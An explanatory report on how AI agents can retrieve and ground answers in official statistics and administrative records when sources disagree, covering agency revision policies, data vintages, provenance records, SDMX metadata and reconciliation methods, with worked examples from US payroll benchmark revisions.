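# Grounding AI agents in authoritative sources when official records conflict

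## Official records, AI agents and the problem of disagreement

Public bodies publish statistics about populations and economies, keep files on individual people, firms and places, and post the rules they apply. People have long looked these things up themselves or asked a clerk, but many now ask an AI system, which searches for the record, reads it and reports what it found. Official records often disagree, and when they do, the system can choose one, present both, or refer the question to a person with the authority to settle it.

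An agent is an AI system built on a language model that searches, calls tools and takes steps towards a goal. If asked to renew a parking permit, it looks up the town's rules, finds the form and fills it in. Retrieval means fetching documents or data when the question is asked and giving them to the model, as when the agent opens the town's fees page. Grounding means basing the answer on those sources rather than on what the model learned in training. A grounded agent quotes the fee on the page, even if the model learned a lower one from last year's version.

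An official statistic is a figure about a whole population or economy that a public body publishes under stated standards, such as the monthly unemployment rate. An administrative record is an entry about one person, firm or place that a public body keeps in order to run a programme, such as the date of birth in a pension office's file. An authoritative source is the source that a law, rule or convention makes responsible for a given fact, though it can still be wrong. The land register, for example, is usually the authoritative source for who owns a house.

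### Public data and AI assistants

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half of them use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products by activity and found that government services and civic obligations came up almost twenty times as often as the time people spend on them would predict. Licences, fines, fees and taxes make up 40.1% of that category and social services 15.4%, according to Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*. Most of these are presumably questions about what one person owes or may claim, and few would be answered by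 a statistic.

*RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a study of public services in 166 countries, distinguishes chatbots, which tell citizens about a service, from agents, which try to reach the service on a citizen's behalf. In the study's tests, agents looked for the official route to a birth certificate. A person who reads a chatbot's wrong answer can question it before anything happens, but an agent relying on the same wrong information may fill in the form before the person has that chance.

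Public bodies have begun to open their data to AI systems. The St. Louis Fed's *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026) introduced a connector that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT query FRED, the bank's free database of economic series. The connector is an MCP server, a program that lets AI systems query a data source through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The US Census Bureau and the Government Publishing Office have also released servers, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* page offers three, and Construction World's *Government Launches Model Context Protocol Server* reports that India has extended its server from 7 statistical products to 21.

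Luke Keller, the Census Bureau's chief innovation officer, described the problem behind this work as an old one that language models amplify: "a lot of our data reaches the public through indirect sources". According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compiles comparative statistics, a figure can lose its reference period (the time it describes), the footnote recording a revision, or the notes on method that a reader needs to judge whether it fits the question.

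A direct connection lets an agent reach the data in fewer steps, but the agent still has to know which figure to request. FRED holds series from organisations around the world, and many of these series measure nearly the same thing. According to the help page for the St. Louis Fed's *FRED MCP Connector*, the assistant uses metadata to choose among similar measures. Metadata is the information published with a figure, such as its units, source and seasonal adjustment.

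### One request, twenty sources

*Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a slide presentation from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), shows how wide that choice can be. It starts from a single request for "economic growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries", the group of seven large advanced economies. One slide lists twenty places where a user might look, including the OECD, the World Bank, the IMF's own databases, the statistical offices of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, several US agencies, and commercial vendors such as Bloomberg and Statista. The next slide lists eleven indicators for the same request. Four concern output, income or spending, including gross domestic product and gross domestic income, and seven concern prices.

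Of the twenty sources listed, FRED and the commercial vendors largely republish data from statistical offices, so when they agree, they may only have copied the same original. The list includes no Japanese office, although Japan belongs to the G7. Some of the price indicators, such as the consumer price index for "all urban consumers", are American series, so an agent that used one for the United States would need to find comparable measures for the other six countries before putting the numbers in one table.

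Tebrake also describes a chatbot that skipped the choice. Asked for a debt figure, it returned 117.1. The IMF's October 2024 database held 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts certain financial assets. The chatbot's number matches neither, though nothing about it looks odd. Tebrake's remedy is a tool called StatGPT, in which the model writes a query and a program runs it against the database. This ensures that the number comes from the source, but somebody still has to choose between gross and net debt.

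### Population figures and case records

Whether that decision can wait depends on what the figure is for. The U.S. Code (2023) defines a "statistical purpose" as the description, estimation or analysis of groups, without identifying the people or organisations in them. A "nonstatistical purpose" is any other use of data in identifiable form, including any that affects the "rights, privileges, or benefits" of a particular respondent. Because the distinction depends on use, the same record can serve both purposes. For example, an employer's unemployment insurance filing helps an office run its insurance programme, and American statisticians also use such filings, in bulk, to correct their estimates of national employment.

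Readers can often leave a disagreement between two published figures about a population unresolved. The Congressional Research Service's *Disentangling the Jobs Report* gives the example of April 2019, when one official release showed US employment falling by 103,000 in a household survey and rising by 263,000 in a payroll survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* explains that the household survey samples about 60,000 households and counts employed people, while the payroll survey samples about 121,000 businesses and government agencies and counts jobs. To be statistically significant at the 90% level, a monthly change must reach roughly 600,000 in the household survey but only 136,000 in the payroll survey. By those thresholds, the rise was significant, but the fall was too small to distinguish from no change.

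A journalist can print both numbers with a sentence of explanation, and the Bureau keeps publishing both because each covers something the other misses. But a law that raises pensions with "inflation" has to name one index, and that choice affects how much pensioners receive.

Suppose a pension office's file gives a woman's birth year as 1960 and the population register gives it as 1961. The office can't compromise between the two dates, because it must either pay her this month or not. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and it leaves her without a pension in the meantime. Records about places and rules can conflict too. A house may be inside the flood zone on one map and outside it on another, or two government pages may give different deadlines for the same application. Some conflicts are harmless, such as a misspelt street name that affects nothing, but many are not, and mistakes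 in handling them have deprived people of money and legal status they were entitled to.

Legal systems often decide in advance which record counts, because someone has to act even when records disagree. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), which governs electronic identification, now defines an "authentic source" as a repository or system that holds attributes of a person, organisation or object and is either considered the primary source of that information or recognised as authentic under law or administrative practice. The definition does not require accuracy. The status confers responsibility, so that others may rely on the entry and know which body to ask for a correction.

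An agent could easily retrieve an official version of the regulation that is not the authoritative one. The EU's official website has a consolidated version, which merges the later amendments into one readable document but carries a notice that it has no legal effect. The authentic versions are the separate acts in the Official Journal.

### Why official sources disagree

In the table below, the examples for the first six causes of disagreement come from employment statistics, mostly the Bureau's two surveys. Only the last cause necessarily means that somebody made a mistake.

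| Cause | Example | Is a source wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Different definition | A person with two jobs counts once among employed people and twice among jobs | No |
| Population covered | The household survey includes farm workers and the self-employed; the payroll survey leaves nearly all of them out | No |
| Reference period | One survey asks about a calendar week, the other about a pay period that can last a month | No |
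| Source data | One figure rests on households' answers, the other on employers' payrolls | Not for that reason alone |
| Seasonal adjustment | Shops hire every December; the adjusted series takes out the usual rise and the raw series keeps it | No |
| Version | The Bureau first estimates March employment from a sample and later replaces the estimate with a fuller count | The earlier figure is out of date |
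| Plain error | A clerk types 1968 for 1986 | Yes |

The causes of disagreement often act together. The Bureau can adjust its household figure towards the payroll definition by removing the self-employed and adding people's second jobs. This brings the two series much closer, but they still diverge at times. Differences between versions need particular care because statistical agencies revise figures on a schedule as well as to correct mistakes, so a revision doesn't imply that the first figure was produced carelessly.

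Case records about the same person can differ because they cover different periods. A tax office may have a man's income for all of last year, while a benefits office has his income for last month. Both entries can be correct, so an agent that treats the difference as a false declaration makes a serious mistake.

How plausible a figure looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025) shows a chart of Chad's exchange rate with a sudden peak in 1994. The peak could pass for a typing mistake, but the currency did lose half its value that year. The same document includes a Google AI answer from February 2025 that gives Indonesia's youth unemployment rate as 16.3% and credits the World Bank. That figure looks plausible, but it was not in the Bank's online database, which had 13.1% for 2023.

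### The steps of an agent's work

An agent that handles disagreement well has to get through seven steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. Find the body responsible for the fact, and its page or dataset. The agent fails if it answers from memory or settles for somebody else's copy.
2. Copy the figure or entry exactly, with its metadata. The usual slip is to take a neighbouring figure, for the wrong year, region or unit.
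3. Compare it with other sources that ought to agree. An agent that stops at the first result never learns that there was a disagreement.
4. Explain the difference, if there is one, by the causes in the table. Here the agent may mistake a difference of definition for an error, or excuse a real error as a difference of definition.
5. Weigh the sources where no explanation accounts for the gap. Five copies of one figure can look like five witnesses.
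6. Check the date, and whether a later version has replaced the source. Otherwise the agent applies a rule that has lapsed. The date attached to a figure can mislead: in FRED it marks the period that the figure describes, not the day of publication.
7. Answer, or refer the matter to someone with the authority to decide it. An agent can fail by quietly picking a winner. It can also refer everything, which leaves the user where they started.

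In practice the steps overlap, since checking dates often provides the explanation sought in step four. But a failure in an early step tends to stay hidden. The World Bank asked Google the same question about youth unemployment in Indonesia and Thailand three times within fifteen minutes and got three different answers, none of which gave a year. Perplexity, another AI search service, took its figure for Thailand from a newspaper article. Someone who asked only once would have seen one confidently stated number and had no reason to go on to step three.

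Errors in copying official figures can also be easy to miss, because the wrong figure may itself be genuine. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), models wrote programs to request data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Giving them the relevant metadata cut the number of requests with the wrong filter from 39 to 4.

In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) classify search agents' failures on questions about government in Canada, the United States and Australia. They distinguish search bypass (the agent never searches), retrieval failure (it searches but does not reach the right page), and two failures in using a page, grounding failure and comprehension failure. Across the ten models they tested, they trace 72.1% of failures to retrieval. The right answer often depends on which level of government is responsible, so the experts who chose the source pages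 identified the responsible body before looking at its website. An agent would do well to work in the same order. However, Liu and colleagues required that a single page contain the answer to each question, so an agent could score perfectly on their benchmark without comparing conflicting sources.

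## How statistical agencies revise figures and record their origin

An AI agent that has found the right statistical agency must still choose which of its figures to use, because agencies revise published figures. They release early estimates for readers who cannot wait for complete data, then replace them as more information arrives. To tell an update from an error, the agent needs to know the agency's revision rules and the figure's history.

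### Routine, major and unscheduled revisions

Eurostat's *Data revision policy* sorts revisions into three kinds. Routine revisions are part of normal production, such as when a country sends in newer data or Eurostat reruns a seasonal adjustment and past months shift a little. Major revisions are rarer, and Eurostat usually plans them well in advance. They follow a change in definitions, new weights for a price index, or new data from a census or another source collected only every five to ten years. Most unscheduled revisions correct errors.

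A benchmark revision aligns a quick estimate with a later, more complete count. In the national accounts, which include gross domestic product (GDP), Eurostat treats it as a major revision, and EU countries carry one out every five years. US payroll statistics have one every year, so an agent can't infer from the term how often a figure will change and has to look up the policy for that series. The IMF's manual on quarterly national accounts describes three overlapping cycles, all of which can revise the same quarter's GDP: quarterly changes as short-term indicators come in, annual changes as fuller yearly data arrive, and occasional large changes after censuses or new international guidelines.

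European statisticians work under a common code of practice. The *Guiding Principles* of Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) quote four of its rules on revisions. Agencies must give advance notice of major revisions and changes in method. They must correct errors as soon as possible and publicise the correction. They must also follow standard, transparent procedures for revisions and regularly analyse past revisions to improve their sources and methods.

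The CMFB (2007), a committee of European statisticians and central bankers, said that an advance notice of a revision should give the main reasons for it, the expected release date and format, and the variables and periods affected. If an agent has this notice and finds an old and a new figure for one of the listed periods, the revision probably explains the difference. Eurostat also includes its revision policy and practice in each dataset's metadata under two fixed headings, so a program can fetch them along with the figure.

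### How Eurostat grades an error

Eurostat has had a separate policy for errors since December 2014 and revised it in July 2020. The policy defines an error as the release of incorrect data because of a handling mistake, a wrong input or missing data. It also counts breaches of confidentiality and the release of data before an embargo ends as errors.

Eurostat classes an error as "significant" if it affects highly market-sensitive data or a headline figure in a news release, harms Eurostat's reputation, or draws substantiated major complaints. Breaches of confidentiality and embargoes are also significant. All other errors, including errors in past data, are "less significant". Eurostat corrects significant errors in news releases immediately through an emergency procedure. It corrects other significant errors by the next regular data release, at 11 a.m. or 11 p.m., if the country responsible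 has supplied the right data. Less significant errors can take up to 30 working days to correct.

When a headline figure is wrong, Eurostat contacts everyone who originally received the news release, including journalists and news agencies. It then posts a new version marked "revised", with an explanation of the error. Eurostat also replies to users who report mistakes, even if the correction has to wait.

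These grades depend largely on publicity and reputation. A wrong number in an old regional table might cost a town part of a grant and still count as less significant, so it could stay online for six weeks after it was discovered. Eurostat would not contact an agent that had saved a headline figure an hour before the correction. The agent would have to return to the page and look for the "revised" mark.

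### Vintages and revision triangles

A vintage is the state of a data series as published on a given date. *Revisions Analysis*, a teaching page on economic indicators, compares it to a photograph of what people knew on that day. Several vintages side by side form a revision triangle. The triangle below uses the page's data to show the percentage growth in euro-area GDP over the previous quarter. The publication dates are approximate because the first estimate comes out about 30 days after a quarter ends.

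| Quarter described | Published around 30 January 2018 | Published around 30 April 2018 | Published around 30 July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.594 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Q1 2018 | – | 0.488 | 0.438 |
| Q2 2018 | – | – | 0.425 |

Each column is a vintage, and each row shows the estimates for one quarter. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the first estimates. If an agent finds 0.488 in a news article from May 2018 and 0.438 in a database, both figures can be accurate copies from the same row.

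Comparisons over time should use figures from a single vintage. In the July vintage, growth slowed by 0.259 percentage points between the last quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2018. An agent that took the 2017 figure from the January vintage and the 2018 figure from the July vintage would calculate a slowdown of only 0.156 points, which does not match the result from any single vintage.

The size of a revision depends on an earlier estimate, P, and a later one, L. For growth rates, the formula is a simple difference:

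R = L − P

For levels, such as a number of jobs, it expresses the difference as a share of the later figure:

R = (L − P) / L

The growth estimate for the first quarter of 2018 thus has a revision of 0.438 − 0.488 = −0.050 percentage points. Some analysts divide a change in level by the earlier figure instead. The result usually differs little, but an agent that compares percentages from two studies should check which method each used.

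Over n periods, two averages summarise an agency's record:

mean revision = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

mean absolute revision = (|R₁| + |R₂| + … + |Rₙ|) / n

The mean revision shows the direction in which figures tend to be revised. If it is clearly negative, the early estimates have tended to be too high. But upward and downward revisions cancel out, so an agency that raised one figure by 200,000 and cut the next by 200,000 would have a mean revision of zero. Its mean absolute revision would be 200,000, which is a better guide to how far the next figure might move.

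In the euro-area data, which cover twelve quarters up to the third quarter of 2020, the mean absolute revision from the first estimate to the second is 0.085 percentage points, and the median is 0.025. The mean overstates the revision in an ordinary quarter because three pandemic quarters in 2020 account for about four fifths of the total.

Analysts also check whether revisions are predictable. According to *Revisions Analysis*, a correlation between revisions and the first estimates suggests that the agency did not fully use the information it had, while a correlation with the later estimates suggests that the revisions added new information. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (Pinheiro and Quinlan, 2026) found that past benchmark revisions to American payroll data still help predict later ones. An agent could use past revisions to forecast the next one, but it should keep the forecast separate from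 the official figure.

### The figure now and the figure known then

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published at least three estimates of the change in US jobs in June 2025. As nteract's *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft* shows, the first estimate, on 3 July 2025, was a gain of 147,000. By 5 September the estimate was a loss of 13,000, and as of 6 March 2026 it was a loss of 20,000.

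If a user asks what happened to employment in June 2025, an agent should give the latest figure, which shows a fall. If the user asks whether a firm acted sensibly when it expanded in mid-July 2025, the agent should use the gain of 147,000, because that was the only figure the firm could have seen. An agent that used the latest figure would blame the firm's managers for ignoring a fall that nobody had yet measured. A question that mentions a past date may call for either figure, and when the wording leaves this unclear, the agent should give both with their publication dates.

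Live databases often show only the newest vintage of a figure, so earlier vintages have to come from an archive. Pinheiro and Quinlan used two archives, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's real-time data collection and the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED.

The Census Bureau released a corrected file for the January 2026 household survey on 11 March, with updated population totals, according to its *CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes* (2026). It archived the original file, which BLS had used for its January report. Anyone who wants to reproduce the unemployment rate as first reported needs the original, even though the corrected file is better.

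### A worked example: payroll employment in March 2025

Each year, BLS replaces its March survey estimate with a fuller count of jobs. About 97% of the jobs in that count come from unemployment insurance records that nearly all employers must file, and the other 3% come from sources such as the Railroad Retirement Board (BLS, 2025).

On 9 September 2025, BLS announced a preliminary revision of −911,000 jobs (−0.6%) for March 2025 in *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). The final revision came on 11 February 2026. Reuters (2026) reported it as −862,000, but Sheehan (2026) reported it as −898,000 in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*.

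The revisions of −898,000 and −862,000 are both correct. BLS reports both in *The Employment Situation* (2026), the first for the seasonally adjusted level and the second for the level without seasonal adjustment. Reuters said its figure was not seasonally adjusted, while Sheehan did not label hers.

Seasonal adjustment explains the 36,000 gap between the two revision figures for March 2025. The −862,000 figure is the difference between two unadjusted levels, one from the survey and one from the fuller count. The −898,000 figure is the difference between the seasonally adjusted levels before and after the revision, 159,275,000 and 158,377,000. It reflects both the new count and new seasonal factors, because BLS re-estimated those factors at the same time.

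By a rough calculation, the new factors appear to account for most of the gap. In March 2024 the raw level was about 99.4% of the adjusted one. If that ratio had held in 2025, a raw revision of −862,000 would have become an adjusted revision of about −867,000. The change in factors would account for the remaining 31,000 or so. The adjusted revision can also be smaller than the raw one. For March 2024 it was −589,000, compared with a raw revision of −598,000.

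BLS calculated the preliminary −911,000 from raw data, so it should be compared with the final figure of −862,000. The preliminary estimate overstated the cut by 49,000. An agent that used −898,000 instead would calculate an error of only 13,000. The previous year's preliminary estimate was much further off, later shrinking from −818,000 to −598,000 (HR Brew, 2025).

An agent could confuse these figures with several others in the same releases. In *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), BLS gives the revision as −861,000 after adjusting for the reconstruction of two banking series. *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026), published on 28 August 2026, gives a preliminary revision of −79,000, or −0.1%, for March 2026.

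| Figure | What changed | Seasonally adjusted? | Status | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −911,000 | Level in March 2025 | No | Preliminary | 9 September 2025 |
| −862,000 | Level in March 2025 | No | Final | 11 February 2026 |
| −861,000 | Level in March 2025, allowing for the reconstructed banking series | No | Final | 11 February 2026 |
| −898,000 | Level in March 2025 | Yes | Final | 11 February 2026 |
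| −1,029,000 | Level in December 2025 | Yes | Preliminary month | 11 February 2026 |
| −403,000 | Job growth during 2025, from 584,000 to 181,000 | Yes | Includes a preliminary month | 11 February 2026 |
| −79,000 | Level in March 2026 | No | Preliminary | 28 August 2026 |

An agent needs the metadata named in the column headings before it calls any two of these figures a contradiction. It must know whether each figure is a level or a change over time, which month it refers to, whether it is seasonally adjusted, whether it is final and when BLS published it. The figures −862,000 and −898,000 differ only because one is seasonally adjusted and the other is not.

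The status also affects how an agent may use a number. BLS does not change its official series when it announces a preliminary revision, and it will not incorporate the final revision for March 2026 until February 2027. An agent asked for the official March 2026 level should therefore report the published level without subtracting the preliminary 79,000, though it can add that BLS expects a small downward revision.

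BLS reports that its benchmark revisions averaged 0.2% of employment in absolute terms over the previous ten years. The yearly revisions in its table for 2015 to 2024 average 231,000 jobs in absolute terms and −103,000 when increases and decreases offset each other. The revision for March 2025 was nearly four times the usual size, while the preliminary revision for March 2026 is about a third of the usual size.

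Fox Business' *US job growth through March revised lower by 911K* (2025) confused the two averages when it reported that the revisions had increased employment by 0.2% on average. The 0.2% is the average size of the revisions regardless of direction, and over those ten years the revisions had on average lowered employment. BLS made a smaller mistake in its February 2026 announcement, which gives the largest revision of the previous ten years as 0.3%, although its own table lists 0.4% for March 2024.

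Such a large revision does not necessarily mean that the payroll survey has stopped working. Pinheiro and Quinlan put the latest one at −0.54%, just outside the ±0.5% range they treat as normal. They tested revisions back to 1980, then back to 1965, and found no point at which the pattern changed.

BLS describes a benchmark revision as the difference between two independent counts, each with its own errors, so the fuller count from tax records can also be wrong. Its early research on the 2025 gap found that businesses had reported fewer jobs in their tax records than in the survey, and that firms that did not answer the survey had reported fewer jobs than those that did. In 2022, BLS found faulty tax-record data for one care industry and used its own estimate instead, which was about 83,000 jobs higher.

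The benchmark also does not show in which months the overcount arose. BLS spreads the March difference backwards in a straight line, so that February gets eleven twelfths of it, January ten twelfths, and the previous April one twelfth. With a raw revision of −862,000, this lowers the April 2024 figure by about 72,000 jobs and the February 2025 figure by about 790,000. HR Brew's figure of around 76,000 fewer jobs a month is 911,000 divided by twelve, so an agent should not present it as a measurement of any particular month.

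### Provenance records

BLS's name and web domain are not enough to establish a number's origin. A page on one of its servers, also headed *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2025), gives the preliminary revision for March 2025 as −818,000, which was the figure for March 2024. The page has a test marker dated January 2026 in its text and an error message at the bottom. A person would probably notice these, but a program that extracts only the number and the domain could record −818,000 as the official figure for March 2025.

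A provenance record describes how a figure came about. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general model for such records. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a dataset or a single figure. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility, so the term is not limited to AI systems.

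For the March 2025 payroll level, a simplified PROV record would link these elements as follows:

1. The survey estimate and the count from tax records are entities.
2. Benchmarking is an activity that used both of them. Seasonal adjustment is another, which turned the benchmarked data into the adjusted level.
3. The adjusted level of 158,377,000 is a new entity that came out of these activities.
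4. BLS is the agent responsible for the work.
5. A "revision" link runs from the new level to the old one, 159,275,000.

A program that holds the old level can use the last link to detect that BLS has replaced it, instead of having only two conflicting numbers. But a PROV record is a claim about how a figure was produced, and a careful record of a faulty calculation doesn't make the result correct.

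An AI agent should save the address, query and response at each step as it works, so that a reviewer can check them. Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and official statistics*, warn that generative AI makes it hard to trace outputs back to inputs. A model asked afterwards where a number came from may name a plausible source that it never opened.

### Dimensions and status flags in SDMX

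Many statistical agencies exchange data using the SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange) standard. Dimensions identify an observation. A payroll series might have dimensions for country, frequency, indicator, seasonal adjustment and month. Attributes add information about the observation, such as its unit or status. The status is usually a one-letter code: A for a normal value, P for provisional, E for estimated, F for forecast and B for a break in the series.

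If seasonal adjustment is a dimension, the raw and adjusted payroll levels have different identifiers, so a program cannot easily mistake one for the other. But the old and new adjusted levels for March 2025 would have identical dimensions because they describe the same thing, and a program could tell them apart only by publication date or version.

A provisional status flag means that a number will probably change, but numbers without the flag can change too. In its February 2026 release, BLS marked December 2025 as preliminary and left March 2025 unmarked, although it re-estimates five years of seasonally adjusted data with every annual benchmark. SDMX's web interface has an option for requesting earlier versions of data, but it works only if the data provider supports it.

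### Two dates for every fact

Keeping earlier versions requires storing both when a fact held, which database designers call valid time, and when someone recorded it, which they call transaction time. For a statistic, these correspond to the reference period and the publication date.

The method also works for case records. Suppose a man moves house on 1 March, the population register records the move on 20 April, and a benefits office sends a letter to his old address on 10 April. If the register keeps both the date of the move and the date it was recorded, a reviewer can see that the office used the address registered at the time and that the delay occurred elsewhere. The office will appear to have ignored the correct record if the register just overwrites the old address. An agent's memory needs the same two dates to keep track of facts that later ones have replaced.

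A complete record for the adjusted payroll level could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value and unit | 158,377 thousand jobs |
| Measure | Total nonfarm payroll employment |
| Area | United States |
| Reference period | March 2025, the pay period that includes the 12th |
| Seasonally adjusted? | Yes |
| Publication date | 11 February 2026 |
| Release | *The Employment Situation* for January 2026, number USDL-26-0169 |
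| Responsible body | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Source data | Payroll survey, unemployment insurance records and smaller sources for jobs outside that system |
| Method | Annual benchmark with updated seasonal factors |
| Replaces | 159,275 thousand |
| Possible changes | Under the five-year rule, annual updates can change this level until February 2030 |
| Retrieval | Date, address and query, which the agent adds itself |

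Most readers would need only the value, measure, month, adjustment and publication date. The agent should keep the other fields so that it can explain a discrepancy later without repeating the search.

### AI-ready data and the missing versions

In 2025 and 2026, statistical organisations began a joint effort to make their data "AI-ready", meaning that AI systems can find, read and interpret them correctly. In its 2025 proposal, the World Bank calls for common metadata standards, wider use of SDMX and a central catalogue of accredited sources. It also recommends notes beside unusual but genuine values, so that AI systems don't mistake them for errors. The Bank worries that AI answers may not use the most recent estimates, but it does not ask agencies to publish vintages or revision histories, so an agency could follow all of its advice without giving users a way to look up the figure that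 was current on an earlier date.

The organisations that sponsor the SDMX standard have made a similar commitment in a joint statement, which promises discoverable, machine-readable statistics with high-quality metadata. They also plan to look into the Model Context Protocol, but they do not mention versions, vintages or revisions. In an earlier version of the statement, the sponsors undertook "to build" a Global Trusted Data Commons, whereas they now speak only of "investigating" one. The current page has no date and does not note the change, so an agent that had saved the earlier promise could not tell from the page that the sponsors had since softened it.

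Eurostat is working on connecting its data to AI systems. *Generative AI for Dissemination* (2026), the abstract of a June conference talk, describes projects that combine the Model Context Protocol with document retrieval and rely on SDMX for structure. Such a system can answer questions about figures as they stood before revision only if its database keeps earlier vintages.

The United Nations has come closer to addressing versions of figures. According to the UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026), in March 2026 the Commission supported a new expert group on AI-readiness, hosted by Rwanda's statistical institute. The seminar behind that decision had described AI-ready data as including a clear indication of provenance and vintage. The decision leaves the details to the group, which must draft its own terms of reference and report to the Commission's session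 in February 2027. The group could turn the seminar's aim into a practical requirement by asking agencies to release every number with its publication date and a link to the figure it replaces.

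## How statistical agencies reconcile figures that disagree

Publication dates explain why an agency's old figure differs from its new one, but not why two current figures from different sources disagree. The agency can publish both and explain the difference, publish both with a separate line for the discrepancy, rank one source above the other, or adjust the figures until they agree. Statisticians call this last option reconciliation when the adjustment follows a stated rule.

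| Choice | When agencies use it | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish both and explain | The sources measure somewhat different things, or nobody knows which is wrong | A single answer; they have to choose, usually knowing less than the agency does |
| Publish both with a discrepancy line | Two measures of the same thing belong to one set of accounts | The location of the error; errors that cancel out don't show at all |
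| Rank one above the other | One source is much more complete but arrives later | The evidence in the lower-ranked source, including any sign that the higher-ranked one is wrong |
| Adjust until they agree | Tables or economic models need figures that add up | The original figures and the size of the gap, unless the agency publishes those too |

### Ranking tax records above a survey

BLS ranks near-complete tax records above its survey estimates of jobs, and its annual benchmark revisions replace the estimates with counts from those records for both the states and the country. Lee and Todd (2026), in *Revisions in State Establishment-based Employment Estimates Effective January 2026*, report that the revisions changed states' September 2025 job totals by 0.9% on average, ignoring direction. The changes ranged from -3.7% in Arkansas to +1.4% in Nevada. National revisions are usually much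 smaller, partly because errors in different states offset each other.

BLS still makes exceptions to the ranking, as it did for a care industry in 2022. During the latest benchmark, it found a substantial increase in taxi and limousine jobs in New York's tax records and left the additional jobs out until it could research them. An agent following the rule that tax records always override the survey would have counted them.

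BLS also forecasts how many jobs new and closing businesses will add or remove, once for the whole country and once for each state. The state forecasts must sum to the national one but don't, so BLS now corrects them every month with what Lee and Todd describe as a ratio adjustment. If the states summed to 110 and the national forecast were 100, BLS would multiply each state's forecast by 100/110. This method assumes the national forecast is correct and makes the largest corrections to the largest states, whether or not their forecasts are the least reliable.

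### Adjusting figures by their reliability

*The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) introduced a method, developed in wartime Britain, for reconciling figures that disagree. The method can adjust every figure, but it changes the least reliable ones most. Richard Stone later won a Nobel prize for his work on national accounts, the tables that record a country's output, income and spending.

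The method needs a measure of reliability for each estimate. The usual one is the variance, which is the average squared error. An estimate with a variance of 4 is typically wrong by about 2. The method then looks for the adjusted figures, x, that satisfy the accounting rules while staying as close as possible to the original estimates, x₀:

minimise (x − x₀)′V⁻¹(x − x₀) subject to Ax = b

V is a table of the variances, which also records how far the errors of different estimates move together. Ax = b states the accounting rules, for example that total spending equals total income. Dividing by V makes it costly to move a reliable figure and cheap to move an unreliable one. The solution is:

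x* = x₀ − VA′(AVA′)⁻¹(Ax₀ − b)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Ax₀ − b is the gap, the amount by which the original figures break the rules. AVA′ is the variance the gap should have if the stated reliabilities are correct. VA′ divides the correction among the figures.

Suppose two sources estimate the same total. One gives 100 with a variance of 4, the other gives 106 with a variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated. The first reconciled figure minus the second must equal zero, so A = (1, −1) and b = 0.

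1. The gap is 100 − 106 = −6.
2. The variance of the gap is 4 + 1 = 5.
3. The estimate of 100 absorbs four fifths of the gap and rises by 4.8. The estimate of 106 absorbs one fifth and falls by 1.2.
4. Both figures become 104.8.

Precision weighting gives the same answer. Precision is one divided by the variance, so the weights are 1/4 and 1:

(100 × 1/4 + 106 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 131 / 1.25 = 104.8

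The variance of the result is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than that of either source. Ranking the sources is an extreme case of the same formula. If an agency gives the second source a variance of zero, the result is 106 and the first source has no influence.

The formula also works when parts don't add up to a separately measured total. Suppose household spending is estimated at 60 (variance 4), investment at 45 (variance 1) and their total at 100 (variance 1). The parts exceed the total by 5. The method lowers spending by 3.33 to 56.67 and investment by 0.83 to 44.17, and raises the total by 0.83 to 100.83, so the parts now match the total apart from rounding. Spending gets most of the correction because its estimate has the largest variance.

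Official publications made little use of the method in the decades after 1942, though researchers showed that it works on a large scale. *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (1984) applied it to 262 accounts for 1975, removing the discrepancies between income, expenditure, production and financial estimates. The calculation relied on subjective judgments of how reliable each source was, made by someone who knew the sources.

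### Wrong variances and shared errors

Those judgements can be badly wrong without the result showing it. In the table, the true variances stay at 4 and 1, and only the agency's beliefs about them change.

| Variances the agency assumes | Reconciled figure | Variance it would report | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 (correct) | 104.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 1 | 103.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 4 (reversed) | 101.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
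| 40 and 10 | 104.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

The last row shows that only the ratio of the variances affects the reconciled figure, although an agency that gets their scale wrong will misstate the figure's accuracy. In the second and third rows, the blend is worse than the better source alone, which has a variance of 1. Combining the two improves on the better source only if the weaker one gets less than 40% of the weight. To stay under that limit, the agency must know which source is weaker and estimate its variance at more than 1.5 times the other's.

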